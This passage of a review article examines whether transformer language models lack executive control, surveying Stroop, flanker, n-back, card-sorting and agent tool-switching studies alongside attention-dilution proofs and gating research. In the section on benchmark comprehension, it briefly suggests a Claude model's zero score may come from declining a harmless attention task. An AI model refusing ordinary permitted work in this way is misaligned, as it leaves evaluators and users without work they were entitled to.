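
This only partly answers Patel. The images contained two words, so they cannot show whether the same features would still work with forty, where the models in Patel's experiment failed. The features are active in many other contexts, and without them the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, so they may help it follow instructions in general. The transcoder also came from the text-only model on which InternVL is based, so it may not describe InternVL exactly. Hu also cautions that a conflicting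 first word may just make the task clearer to the model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the journal abstract's claim that transformers fail to increase control as interference rises. Twelve of Hu's models seemed to increase it, at least from one word to the next.

A direct test would train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with a built-in controller and one without, and test both on long lists. Patel concedes that more training would probably fix the Stroop task, so "inherent" can only refer to control that carries over to other tasks. This experiment used only Stroop lists.

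## Other tests of executive function and the effect of model size

If transformers lack executive control in general, they should fail other tests that need it, and keep failing as they get larger. Several groups have tested this, mostly with written versions of laboratory psychology tasks.

### Conflict tasks in text

*CogBattery* gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Each item in its Stroop test consisted of a word and a written colour label, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. The models averaged 92.6% accuracy when the two agreed and 55.5% when they conflicted, whereas conflict lowers people's accuracy by only about five points on the ordinary Stroop task. On 37.6% of the conflicting items, the models answered with the word instead of the label.

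Since this version contains no images, a weak colour signal from an image encoder cannot explain the errors. But the written version changes what the test measures. Adults have read words for decades and seldom name ink colours, which is why the word interferes with naming the colour. Here the ink colour and the word are both given as text, and a model may have no more practice with one than with the other, so the task is a little like copying the right box from a form.

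Three other tests in the battery require control. The flanker task is a written version of the test with misleading neighbouring arrows that Fan's group gave to students. In the go/no-go task, the model responds to one colour and holds back for another. In the 2-back task, it sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter two places earlier. The table gives error rates in percentage points. For the Stroop and flanker tasks, these are the extra errors that conflict causes.

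| Test | People | All 54 models | Gap for all models | Gap for the nine models with 27 billion weights or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, extra errors | 5.1 | 37.1 | +32.0 | +4.3 |
| Flanker, extra errors | 5.9 | 12.5 | +6.5 | +10.0 |
| Go/no-go, responses that should have been withheld | 21.4 | 25.4 | +4.0 | −21.4 |
| 2-back, false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1 | 32.8 | +25.7 | +35.1 |

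The Stroop row gives some support to those who expect scaling to suffice. As a group, the nine larger models had only slightly more interference than people, and six had no more. They answered directly, without a stage of written reasoning, so Patel could not attribute the result to scaffolding. But nine models are few, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.1 to +14.2 points. The researchers also fitted a trend across all 54 models and found no reliable decline in interference with size. The models answered one item at a time, so the result does not show how they would perform on the forty-word lists that GPT-4o failed.

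The other rows do not follow the same pattern. The nine larger models made no go/no-go errors, but they accepted even more false matches on the 2-back task than the smaller models did. CogBattery includes no closed models, so it provides no direct evidence about the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found less benefit from size. They tested six open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on a flanker task with letters. The model had to give one response if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was B or V. To keep the results from depending on one choice of words, the team used thirty versions of the prompt. When the surrounding letters called for the wrong response, the models were right 40 to 60% of the time, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Guessing would also give about 50%, but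 a guessing model would miss half of the easy items too, and these models got most of them right. The surrounding letters probably decided many of the answers.

Written reasoning removed most of this weakness. Accuracy on the conflicting items rose from 47% to 91% in an 8-billion-weight Llama model when the team used a variant trained to reason, and from 64% to 98.5% in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The reasoning ran to several hundred tokens, on a task that takes people less than half a second. It was just as long when all the letters called for the same response as when they conflicted. Patel would regard this as a workaround, and the length of the reasoning gives him some support, but the models wrote it themselves.

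### Interference that does not cause errors

A model can answer correctly even when a habitual association makes a wrong answer more likely. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this effect from the model's output probabilities. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same new meaning to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

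Wang subtracts the log probability of "hospital" from that of "forest". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, the difference was 8.03 with "doctor" and 16.78 with "class". These are natural logarithms, so the right answer, "forest", was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" in the first case and about 19 million times as probable in the second. The familiar meaning therefore reduced this ratio by a factor of more than 6,000, but "forest" remained far more probable than "hospital".

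Wang found interference in all 11 open models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion weights. Averaged over items, it reduced the odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of about 4 to 15, depending on the model. Larger models showed less interference. If Wang's measure of size uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in weights would roughly halve the factor. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had about the same effect as that tenfold increase, which suggests that training can strengthen control without changing the architecture. The trend with size may not continue in models a hundred times larger.

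Wang's other experiment bears on Patel's view that control has to inhibit the habit. In five of the smallest models, Wang copied internal activity from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three points: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the later question. This restored 92 to 106% of the right answer's lost advantage. Wang then took the activity for the new meaning from an unrelated item instead. The familiar answer still became weaker, but the right answer lost much more support than before, and the recovery shrank in every case. In these models, then, suppressing the habit was not enough, because the new answer also needed support of its own. This fits one of the two explanations of human inhibition that Miyake and colleagues could not tell apart. All the items were pairs of opposites, such as "small" redefined as "big", so other kinds of conflict may work differently.

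### Rules that change without warning

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is the classic test of shifting, another executive function. A participant matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule is correct. The experimenter says only whether each match is right, and after a while changes the rule without saying so. The participant has to notice that the old rule has stopped working and find the new one.

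The six models tested by de Langis and colleagues got between 12 and 32% of the cards right when they received instructions like those for people. Healthy adults get about 77%, and a player who picked one of the three possible rules at random each time would get 33%. Some models did better when the prompt spelled out a strategy, and the two largest reached about 50%. Models trained to reason gained less here than on the flanker task. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model got 47%, but a reasoning version of Llama got 14%, less than half the score of the ordinary version. Some models were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

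If habit had caused the errors, the models would have kept using the old rule after it stopped working. They did this on only 2 to 9% of cards, and most of their errors followed neither the old rule nor the new one. They seem never to have properly learned a rule, so there was no habit to override. However, an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), put old-rule errors at 31 to 50% for the same six models. The two versions differ so much that it would be unwise to rely heavily on the type of error.

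Newer models do far better. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models from 2025, most of them closed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their version of the card-sorting test, the rule changed after the player made five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of cards the player needed, so one wrong guess before a perfect run gives 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their previous moves, as the models always could. On written cards, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. The models did better on card sorting than on the study's other two tests. Haznitrama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guangfu Hao and colleagues that also reported human-level flexibility.

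This contrast with the 2024 models does not isolate the effect of size, because the newer models had more training in reasoning, could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning per card, and were scored differently. Still, an inability to shift between rules seems unlikely to be built into the transformer if transformers from 2025 can shift between them as well as people, at least in text and with time to reason.

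The tests were harder when presented as images. In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are no longer worth opening. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information was also given as text. In card sorting with images, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Both errors are failures to stay on a goal, and they are the study's best evidence for Patel's view.

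### Agents and games

In practical work, a model often has to change its habits when conditions change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests this ability in agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns and had three groups of tools for the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Up to three times in a session, the working group changed without notice, and the agent could learn this only from failed calls.

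Ye calculates the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplies these shares to get the score. An agent that calls all three groups every time completes every task but scores only a third after one change and a ninth after two. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, similarly lost points because it kept calling the other groups alongside the working one. It scored 0.14 while completing at least 69% of its turns in every version of the schedule. Ye then added a short instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and to switch after a failure.

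| Model | Periods in which the agent never varied its choice of tools | Score with the normal prompt | Score with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5's low first score is therefore a poor measure of what it could do. It was calling several tools as a precaution, and it shifted well after a single instruction. The same instruction hardly helped the two weakest models, which suggests that they have real difficulty abandoning a routine. The two models that did well with the instruction also ranked highest on a general index of capability, but four models are too few to establish a correlation. A critic could add that GPT-5.5 had to be told the strategy, which people usually work out for themselves.

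Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to fill the gaps in testing that Burnell and colleagues identified. The organisers offered $200,000 in prizes and accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two creators describes it in a blog post (zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*). It consists of simple turn-based games whose conditions change partway through. In the farm games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources directly and building a farm that produces them later, and then the target changes. In the battle games, the player must find out by trial which of three creatures beats which opponent. Five human testers found the games trivial, but they were not trivial for some leading models.

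The blog post gives examples of failure instead of scores. In one farm game, Claude Haiku had worked for five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building because it had to finish what it had started. In a battle game, the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model found the best match-up on its third turn but rechecked worse ones for about ten more turns. By the time it settled on a plan, the rules had reversed, and it did not explore again.

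The Haiku example resembles the behaviour of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who may do the habitual thing even when they know the instruction, but healthy people make similar mistakes with half-finished projects. One game cannot show how common the mistake is, and Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range. zxsimon also acknowledges that Turn Bench does not closely match real tasks or show that its results are stable across different prompts.

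### Did the model understand the task?

A psychologist who gets strange answers from a volunteer can ask whether the instructions were clear. Language models' responses rarely indicate confusion, so a test meant to measure executive control can end up measuring comprehension without anyone noticing.

Hu and Lewis (2024) investigated this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* using the *n*-back task, in which the player compares each letter with the one *n* places earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did much worse as *n* rose from one to three, and concluded that the model's working memory held about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis asked each model to name the earlier letter it was using for the comparison, to see which task it was actually doing.

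The weakest models, which had 8 to 32 billion weights, were perfect at 1-back but named the right letter only 9 to 15% of the time at 2-back. They nearly always named the letter one place back, even after a worked example of 24 letters. A person who did this in a laboratory would have misunderstood the instructions rather than reached a limit on memory. The strongest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back. When it first saw examples of each easier version, its score at 10-back rose to 72%.

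The middle group is the most relevant to executive control. GPT-3.5 and a 27-billion-weight Gemma model began with the correct task and were right about half the time at 2-back. Gemma gradually slid into 1-back during a sequence. When Hu and Lewis filled its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it became more likely to keep giving them, whereas correct earlier answers had a much weaker influence. This is direct evidence of the kind of slide that may lie behind the failures on long Stroop lists. Because Gemma started with the right task, the slide was a failure to keep to the task, not a misunderstanding of it. Patel says transformers are prone to such failures, but the larger Llama model mostly avoided them with the same basic architecture.

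Comprehension is a problem for the flanker results as well. In their 2025 version, de Langis and colleagues acknowledged that models might have trouble with the idea of the "center" of a string, which would produce the same errors as poor control. Only 18 of the 54 models in *CogBattery* beat chance on flanker items whose arrows all pointed the same way, so we can learn little about distraction from the other 36 models' results on the harder items. Among the 18 that passed, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it did in people. This check is imperfect, because a model can pass it by reading any arrow in the row.

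A score of zero in the contest's attention track probably has a similar cause. An entrant's post on Astana Hub, the site of a technology park in Kazakhstan, describes 18 tasks that mixed instructions with distracting text from current news. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 16 models, with 0.72 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and generally stronger model, scored zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.08. Each task gave partial credit, so a capable model that never earns any is more likely to be declining the task or answering in a form that the scorer does not accept than failing to suppress irrelevant information, as the entrant concluded. Without examples of the failed answers, the scores are not good evidence about attention.

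Written tests also remove the time pressure that makes many of these tasks hard. In go/no-go, people press a key so often and fast that they press it when they should not. A model that reads a colour word and answers whenever it is ready has no such impulse to restrain, so the larger models' perfect scores are weak evidence of inhibition. On the Stroop task, some human errors come from haste. People with unlimited time would presumably make fewer, so the true gap between people and models may be wider than the measured one.

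Nobody gave the CogBattery versions to people, and changing a test's format can change scores a lot. Haznitrama and colleagues tried picture and written versions of a standard reasoning test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. People got 81% of the picture puzzles right in earlier research, but the nine volunteers who tried the written versions got only about 44%. The models did better with text. The choice of format can therefore favour either people or machines.

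### One faculty or several

Patel's proposal assumes that the failures have a common cause, because otherwise a single controller could not fix them all. If they do, a model that does well on one test of control should tend to do well on the others.

CogBattery tested whether grouping tasks by human faculty helps predict how models score. It sorted its 13 tests into five groups, one of which, cognitive control, contained the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. It first predicted each model's score on a test from the model's general level on the other 12, then added the model's scores on the other tests in the same group. It always made predictions for a family of models not used to fit the method. Adding the group scores reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the benefit could easily be zero. Of the 600,600 possible ways to sort the tests into groups of those sizes,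 14.6% worked at least as well as the grouping by human faculty.

This doesn't prove that the human categories are meaningless for models, because about 85% of the random groupings did worse than the psychologists' grouping. But the researchers also simulated models whose abilities clustered about as strongly as people's do. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the psychologists' one, so the test would probably have detected a human-like organisation in the 54 models if there had been one. The simulation is only a rough guide, because it took the strength of human clustering from just five tests.

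Overall ability separated the models much better. A single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, and a model's position on it correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of its size. Haznitrama and colleagues found a stronger general factor in ten ordinary benchmarks, accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models. But their hardest written card-sorting test correlated at only 0.24 with another benchmark of task switching, although both are supposed to measure flexibility. With ten models, that correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

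Tests of control are only loosely related in people as well. The two tests that Fan's group used correlated at 0.22, and CogBattery notes that a task can produce a dependable effect in everyone without reliably ranking individuals. So the weak grouping of tests among models is not by itself a sign that they lack a human faculty. It does make a single missing component a weaker explanation of the whole pattern, in which larger models come close to people on short Stroop items, never fail at go/no-go and do worse than small models on 2-back.

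Patel could reply that correlations show only differences between models. If every transformer lacked the same controller, its absence would lower all their scores and would not show up as a cluster. He would then have to explain why models without that controller can sort cards as flexibly as people. His best answer would be that they do so only by writing out their reasoning.

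## Whether transformer attention can hold a goal against distraction

Patel distrusts written reasoning because he thinks the underlying model lacks executive control. He told Dolan that self-attention can place only a soft constraint on the habit of reading words, whereas executive control would place a hard one. Part of this claim is mathematical, because softmax divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in a text, however many there are. The rest depends on how trained networks distribute that weight, and on whether human control is as hard a constraint as Patel thinks.

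### Why the weights spread out

Suppose an instruction takes up one token, and a self-attention operation gives it a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, so the instruction counts for about 148 and each distractor for 1. In a text of *n* tokens, the instruction's share of the weight is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + (n-1)}$$

The table gives this share for texts of four lengths, and shows what happens if the instruction scores 10 instead.

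| Tokens in the text | Share with a score of 5 | Share with a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The distractors are no stronger in the last row than in the first, but there are many more of them. A higher score for the instruction makes up for this only until the text gets longer. To keep the same share of attention, the instruction's lead has to grow by about 2.3 points each time the number of distractors rises tenfold, because *e* to the power 2.3 is about 10. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that ordinary training may not produce such a lead when a few relevant facts are scattered through a lot of filler.

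Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no standard transformer can keep up forever. Suppose that scores can never rise above some ceiling *M* or fall below some floor *m*. Then the favoured token counts for at most $e^M$, and all *n* tokens together count for at least $n e^m$, so no token's share can exceed

$$\frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

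This shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The rest of the proof shows that the scores have upper and lower limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its starting vectors come from a finite list. Each layer then either applies a continuous function to every vector separately or takes weighted averages of vectors. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another bounded region. The model's weights therefore set limits on the scores that hold however long the text is.

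How soon this matters depends on the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a head (one of the parallel self-attention operations within a layer). Veličković and colleagues measured it while a 2-billion-weight Gemma model processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average spread was 5.7, which lets a head give any one token at most about 7% of its weight in a text of this length. The widest was 14.8, which allows 99.8%, and the text would have to reach about 2.6 million tokens before that maximum fell to 50%. So most heads could not have focused on one token in this text, though many may serve functions that don't require it.

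In a separate experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax after training raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%. Sharpening helps little if the wrong item has the highest score, which becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that the same spreading of attention weights causes failures to find the right document in collections of around a million tokens.

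The proof assumes fixed weights and text that grows without limit, so it has much less bearing on a list of forty words. For texts up to any given length, a large enough lead in attention score keeps the instruction's share of attention as high as we like, and developers can train for the lengths they need. The theorem also applies equally to distractors, since every token's share shrinks as the text grows.

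A signal can survive even when it gets a small share of the attention. Suppose the instruction in the 1,000-token text gets 13% of the weight and has the value vector (10, 0). If the distractors' values cancel one another, the blend is (1.3, 0). Rescaling that vector to a standard length gives the same result as rescaling (10, 0), so the dilution does no harm. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) uses a similar rescaling step to recover signals that long sequences have diluted. But if every distractor has the value (0, 10), the blend is (1.3, 8.7), and rescaling leaves the distractors just as dominant. Spreading attention therefore does the most harm when the distractors' values point in the same direction, as they may on a Stroop list, where every word strengthens the same habit of reading.

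Real models can also do well when their attention is spread thinly. In the *n*-back study by Hu and Lewis, no attention head in either Llama model put as much as 10% of its attention on the letter the model had to retrieve. One head in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters put 72% there, yet the larger Llama model performed best in the study.

### Remembering one bit

Holding a goal amounts to storing something, ignoring what comes next, and retrieving it when it is time to act. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to its simplest form. Each sequence is made up of three kinds of instruction, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" means the digit doesn't matter, and after "read" the model has to produce the digit most recently stored. In an everyday version, Alice turns the light off, Bob eats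 an apple and then a banana, Alice turns the light on, Bob eats another banana, and the reader has to say whether the light is on.

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on 512-token sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". They then tested the networks on sequences with 98% "ignore", where the last "write" might be far back, and on sequences with only 10%, where the stored digit kept changing. The transformers did almost perfectly on sequences like those in training, but made scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues called attention glitches, on both other kinds. Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could have very different error rates.

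By contrast, a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had trained on a twentieth of the data. Built-in gates control what enters an LSTM's memory, what stays and what comes out. This result is some of the best evidence for Patel's view that a dedicated component can do what self-attention does unreliably. But the gates are not hard constraints, because each takes a learned value between 0 and 1. Transformers also overtook recurrent networks in language, despite any advantage these gates have in remembering one bit.

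Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to prevent these errors. Penalising spread-out attention during training cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but the resulting networks sometimes put nearly all their attention on the wrong "write". More layers, more data of the same kind and longer training all helped a little. Adding training sequences with very many or very few "ignore" instructions helped by far the most, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable errors in more than 300,000 test predictions.

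### Finding the right item and failing to use it

Work on the *n*-back task raised a similar suspicion about softmax, which later work by one of the same researchers largely removed. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) started from the theory of executive attention, which holds that control rather than storage limits working memory. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on the task, and its attention weights gradually concentrated on the letter *n* places back. As *n* rose from one to six, accuracy fell and the weights became more spread out, so they suggested that the spreading might cause the limit. However, most of their networks with two layers or more heads scored above 95%, with only slight declines.

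Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this suggestion on 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each test sequence contained four lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at the wrong distance, such as one place too far back. In the 2-back task, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of the lures one position away from the target but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

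When the models missed a true match, the important heads still gave the target at least as much weight as its neighbours 84 to 93% of the time, depending on *n*. This suggests that spread-out weights did not cause most of these errors. Gong also trained a simple classifier to tell true matches from lures using the models' internal activity. Given one of each in the 2-back task, the classifier picked the true match practically every time, while the models' own answers favoured it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity contained the position information, but their answers made little use of it.

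Gong then altered the models while they ran and measured the effect with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling matches from non-matches.

| Change to the model | Typical effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the weights of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letters the distractors were | +0.60 |
| Remove the same amount in random directions | −0.03 |
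| Remove the information about the target letter | −1.54 |

Weakening the distractors helped in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model's score, with 14 billion weights, rose from 1.60 to 3.38 on the 3-back task, well above its unaided score of 2.42 on the easier 2-back task. Gong had to specify which letter was the target, so the procedure can reveal the cause of the errors but can't be used to fix them.

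These results fit Patel's remedy better than his diagnosis. The models found the right item, but competing content then corrupted the decision, and suppressing that content improved their answers. A controller that inhibits distractors might do the same. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also attributes retrieval failures to interference, in tests that included models with at least 150 billion weights. The models had to report the current value after earlier ones had been replaced, and they tended to do worse when the values were longer. The study suggests improving resistance to interference or building executive control into the architecture.

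But self-attention does not make this limit unavoidable. When Gong trained small transformers from scratch on the *n*-back task, adding a second layer removed the decline, and d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 from 1-back to 6-back. The first layer can copy the letter from *n* places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. The language models have 6 to 48 layers, more than enough for this solution, but they had not learned it. Gong also found that a recurrent network, which has no softmax weights over earlier tokens, did worse as *n* grew, so it is harder to attribute the problem to the transformer.

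### A gate that nobody designed

Neuroscientists usually explain people's ability to protect information from distraction as the result of gating. On this account, groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex act as separate addresses in memory. Deeper structures, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, open an input gate to let new information into an address and an output gate to use what is stored there. Patel also uses the term "gating", by which he means the general control that he doubts scaling will produce.

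Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, looked for gates inside a plain transformer. They adapted a task that psychologists had designed to test theories of gating. The network keeps track of two numbered registers, each holding an arbitrary symbol. At each of ten steps in a sequence, it receives a new symbol for one register and answers whether that symbol is the "same" as the one stored there or "different". It is also told either to store the new symbol in place of the old one or to ignore it. To answer correctly, the network has to keep the two registers separate and prevent ignored symbols from changing what they hold.

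Traylor and colleagues used a tiny network with two layers of two attention heads each and none of the other processing layers that a normal transformer has. It reached 100% accuracy after training on 6 million examples. To find out how, they used path patching. They ran the network on two sequences that differed in one word, copied a chosen piece of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. This shows whether that piece causes the answer, which looking at the weights alone would not.

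The keys worked as an input gate. Normally, "store" items received 86.8% of the attention weight in the second layer and "ignore" items 0.4%. When Traylor and colleagues replaced only a stored item's key with the key it would have had under an "ignore" instruction, the item lost its attention weight in every test. The queries worked as an output gate. Changing only the query to specify the other register moved the weight to the item stored there and changed the answer accordingly. Ordinary training produced these gates, whereas brain modellers had built similar ones into their networks by hand.

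This is direct evidence against the idea that protecting a goal requires a designed component, but the demonstration is small. When Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different random starting points, only 5 answered every question correctly. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, and many of them failed the tests for gating, so they had probably learned shortcuts. The best simple shortcut the researchers tried scored 80%. They did not test whether the gates would still work with more registers or unfamiliar symbols. Patel expects training to produce task-specific gates, and a network that needed millions of examples of one task is consistent with that.

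### Soft control in models of the human mind

The classic model of how people do the Stroop task treats human control as a soft constraint, although the contrast between soft and hard constraints assumes that it is hard. In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) argued against the traditional view that a process is either automatic or not, and built a neural network in which automaticity comes in degrees. The network has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours, and both lead to the same set of possible answers. The reading pathway is stronger because it has had more practice. According to *HiTEC*, which presents a later model of perception and action, additional "task demand" units represent the instruction and change which pathway dominates.

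Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The word pathway has a strength of 2 and the colour pathway a strength of 1. Each pathway contains a unit whose activity is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where *x* is its input. Each unit's input starts at −4, which keeps the unit nearly silent. The printed word adds 2 to the word unit's input, the ink adds 2 to the colour unit's input, and an instruction adds 4 to the input of the unit for the relevant task. When the instruction is to name the colour, the colour unit has an input of 2 and an activity of 0.88, while the word unit has an input of −2 and an activity of 0.12. The support for each answer is the unit's activity multiplied by the strength of its pathway.

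| Instruction | Support for the ink colour | Support for the printed word |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Read the word | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| No instruction | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The first row shows the Stroop effect. The colour determines the answer, but the word reduces its lead, and in the full model a smaller lead means a slower answer. The ink colour hardly interferes with reading, as Stroop found. In the last row, the printed word determines the answer because its pathway is stronger. A network whose instruction signal fades would therefore shift from naming colours to reading words, as GPT-4o seems to have done on long lists.

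LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* describes control in this model as extra support for the weaker pathway, and adds that researchers have applied the same model, with different labels, to a wide range of other tasks. Control never blocks the habit. Patel could point out that the reading unit stays damped until an instruction activates it, which is closer to inhibition than to adding support for the right answer. But the damping is a matter of degree. On this account, people perform better than language models because their instruction signal is strong and steady, and because they can wait for the evidence to build up.

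The 1990 model does support Patel in another way, because its designers put in the task demand units by hand. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, left more of the work to training. One of the team was Matthew Botvinick, who also helped to write DeepMind's list of cognitive faculties. They gave an artificial agent two identical recurrent networks that receive the same information. One proposes a default action, and the other can overrule it. Training rewards the agent for succeeding at its tasks, but subtracts two costs:

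$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,(\text{complexity of the default} + \text{departure from the default})$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the two penalties matter. The first comes from adding noise to the default network's weights in a way that favours simple rules. The second measures how far the final choice differs from the default. Suppose the word RED appears in blue ink, the default network gives "red" a probability of 90%, and the second network has to give "blue" 95%. The second penalty is then about 2.0. If the ink is red and the second network gives "red" 95%, the penalty is only about 0.02. The agent therefore does best when it handles common cases by habit and spends effort only where the habit would be wrong.

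After training on the Stroop task, the default network responded only to the word, ignoring the instruction and the ink colour. The controlling network represented the instruction and overrode the default mainly when the task was to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word. The agent was slowest on those trials, as people are. When it could choose between blocks of trials, it preferred those with fewer conflicts, much as people avoid mental effort. In a navigation task, removing the controlling network left an agent that ignored its instructions and went to the most familiar destination, like the patients with prefrontal damage.

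The theory also gives a reason to expect such control to be general. An agent trained with the two penalties learned related new tasks faster than one trained without them, which is closer to what Patel wants from a controller than good scores on one test. But the design is a compromise between his view and the scaling view. The researchers decided in advance to use two networks, penalize one for its complexity and let the other determine the final output, while training determined what each network learned. The experiments did not show whether a single large network would divide itself in this way, and their tasks were less varied than those people handle.

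### What a transformer can compute and what it learns

Written reasoning changes what a transformer can compute. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups hundreds of times. A person can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. A transformer that has to answer without writing out its reasoning must process the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that a fixed number of layers can't solve problems of this type for sequences of every length, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

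In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. A transformer that can write about as many steps as its input is long can imitate any machine that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the positions of the ball. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Writing only a few steps helps very little. The proofs also let the numbers inside the network become more precise as the text grows, but precision on real hardware is limited.

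Keeping to one instruction is easier than following the cups, because the instruction does not change. In Liu and colleagues' terms, it is one "write" followed by many "ignores", and they proved that a two-layer transformer can handle such sequences without writing out intermediate steps. So the theory gives no reason to think a transformer answering directly cannot do a forty-word Stroop task.

However, these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on its examples, so it does little to fix an error that those examples almost never reveal. Suppose a network fails only when the last fifty instructions were all "ignore". In the training sequences that Liu and colleagues used, where 80% of instructions were "ignore", it would fail on about one "read" in 70,000. In their test with 98% "ignore" instructions, it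 would fail on more than a third.

Written steps help with learning as well as with computation, because each step is a simpler problem. Liu and colleagues accept that earlier work shows this, but they expect glitches to survive inside individual steps. A model that writes down its goal still has to retrieve it correctly each time. Similar support helps people with prefrontal damage. According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the journal version of Moskovitz and colleagues' theory, the patients who drifted to familiar places found their way better when they were frequently reminded of the goal or rehearsed it aloud. A warning signal that did not mention the goal did not help. Patel could take this as support for treating written reasoning as a crutch, since the reminders helped people whose executive control was damaged. But healthy people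 also repeat instructions to themselves, and we don't usually conclude that they lack executive control.

Training on the rare cases worked best on the flip-flop task. But this result does not test Patel's prediction that training won't carry over to new kinds of conflict, because the networks had been trained on all three kinds of sequence in the tests.

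## What brain-inspired designs and new attention mechanisms have achieved

If ordinary training leaves a transformer with unreliable control, engineers can change its design instead of its training examples. Some have copied ideas from the brain, and others have altered self-attention for practical reasons. A third approach keeps the network unchanged and adds external software that keeps it on task.

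### A slow planner and a fast worker

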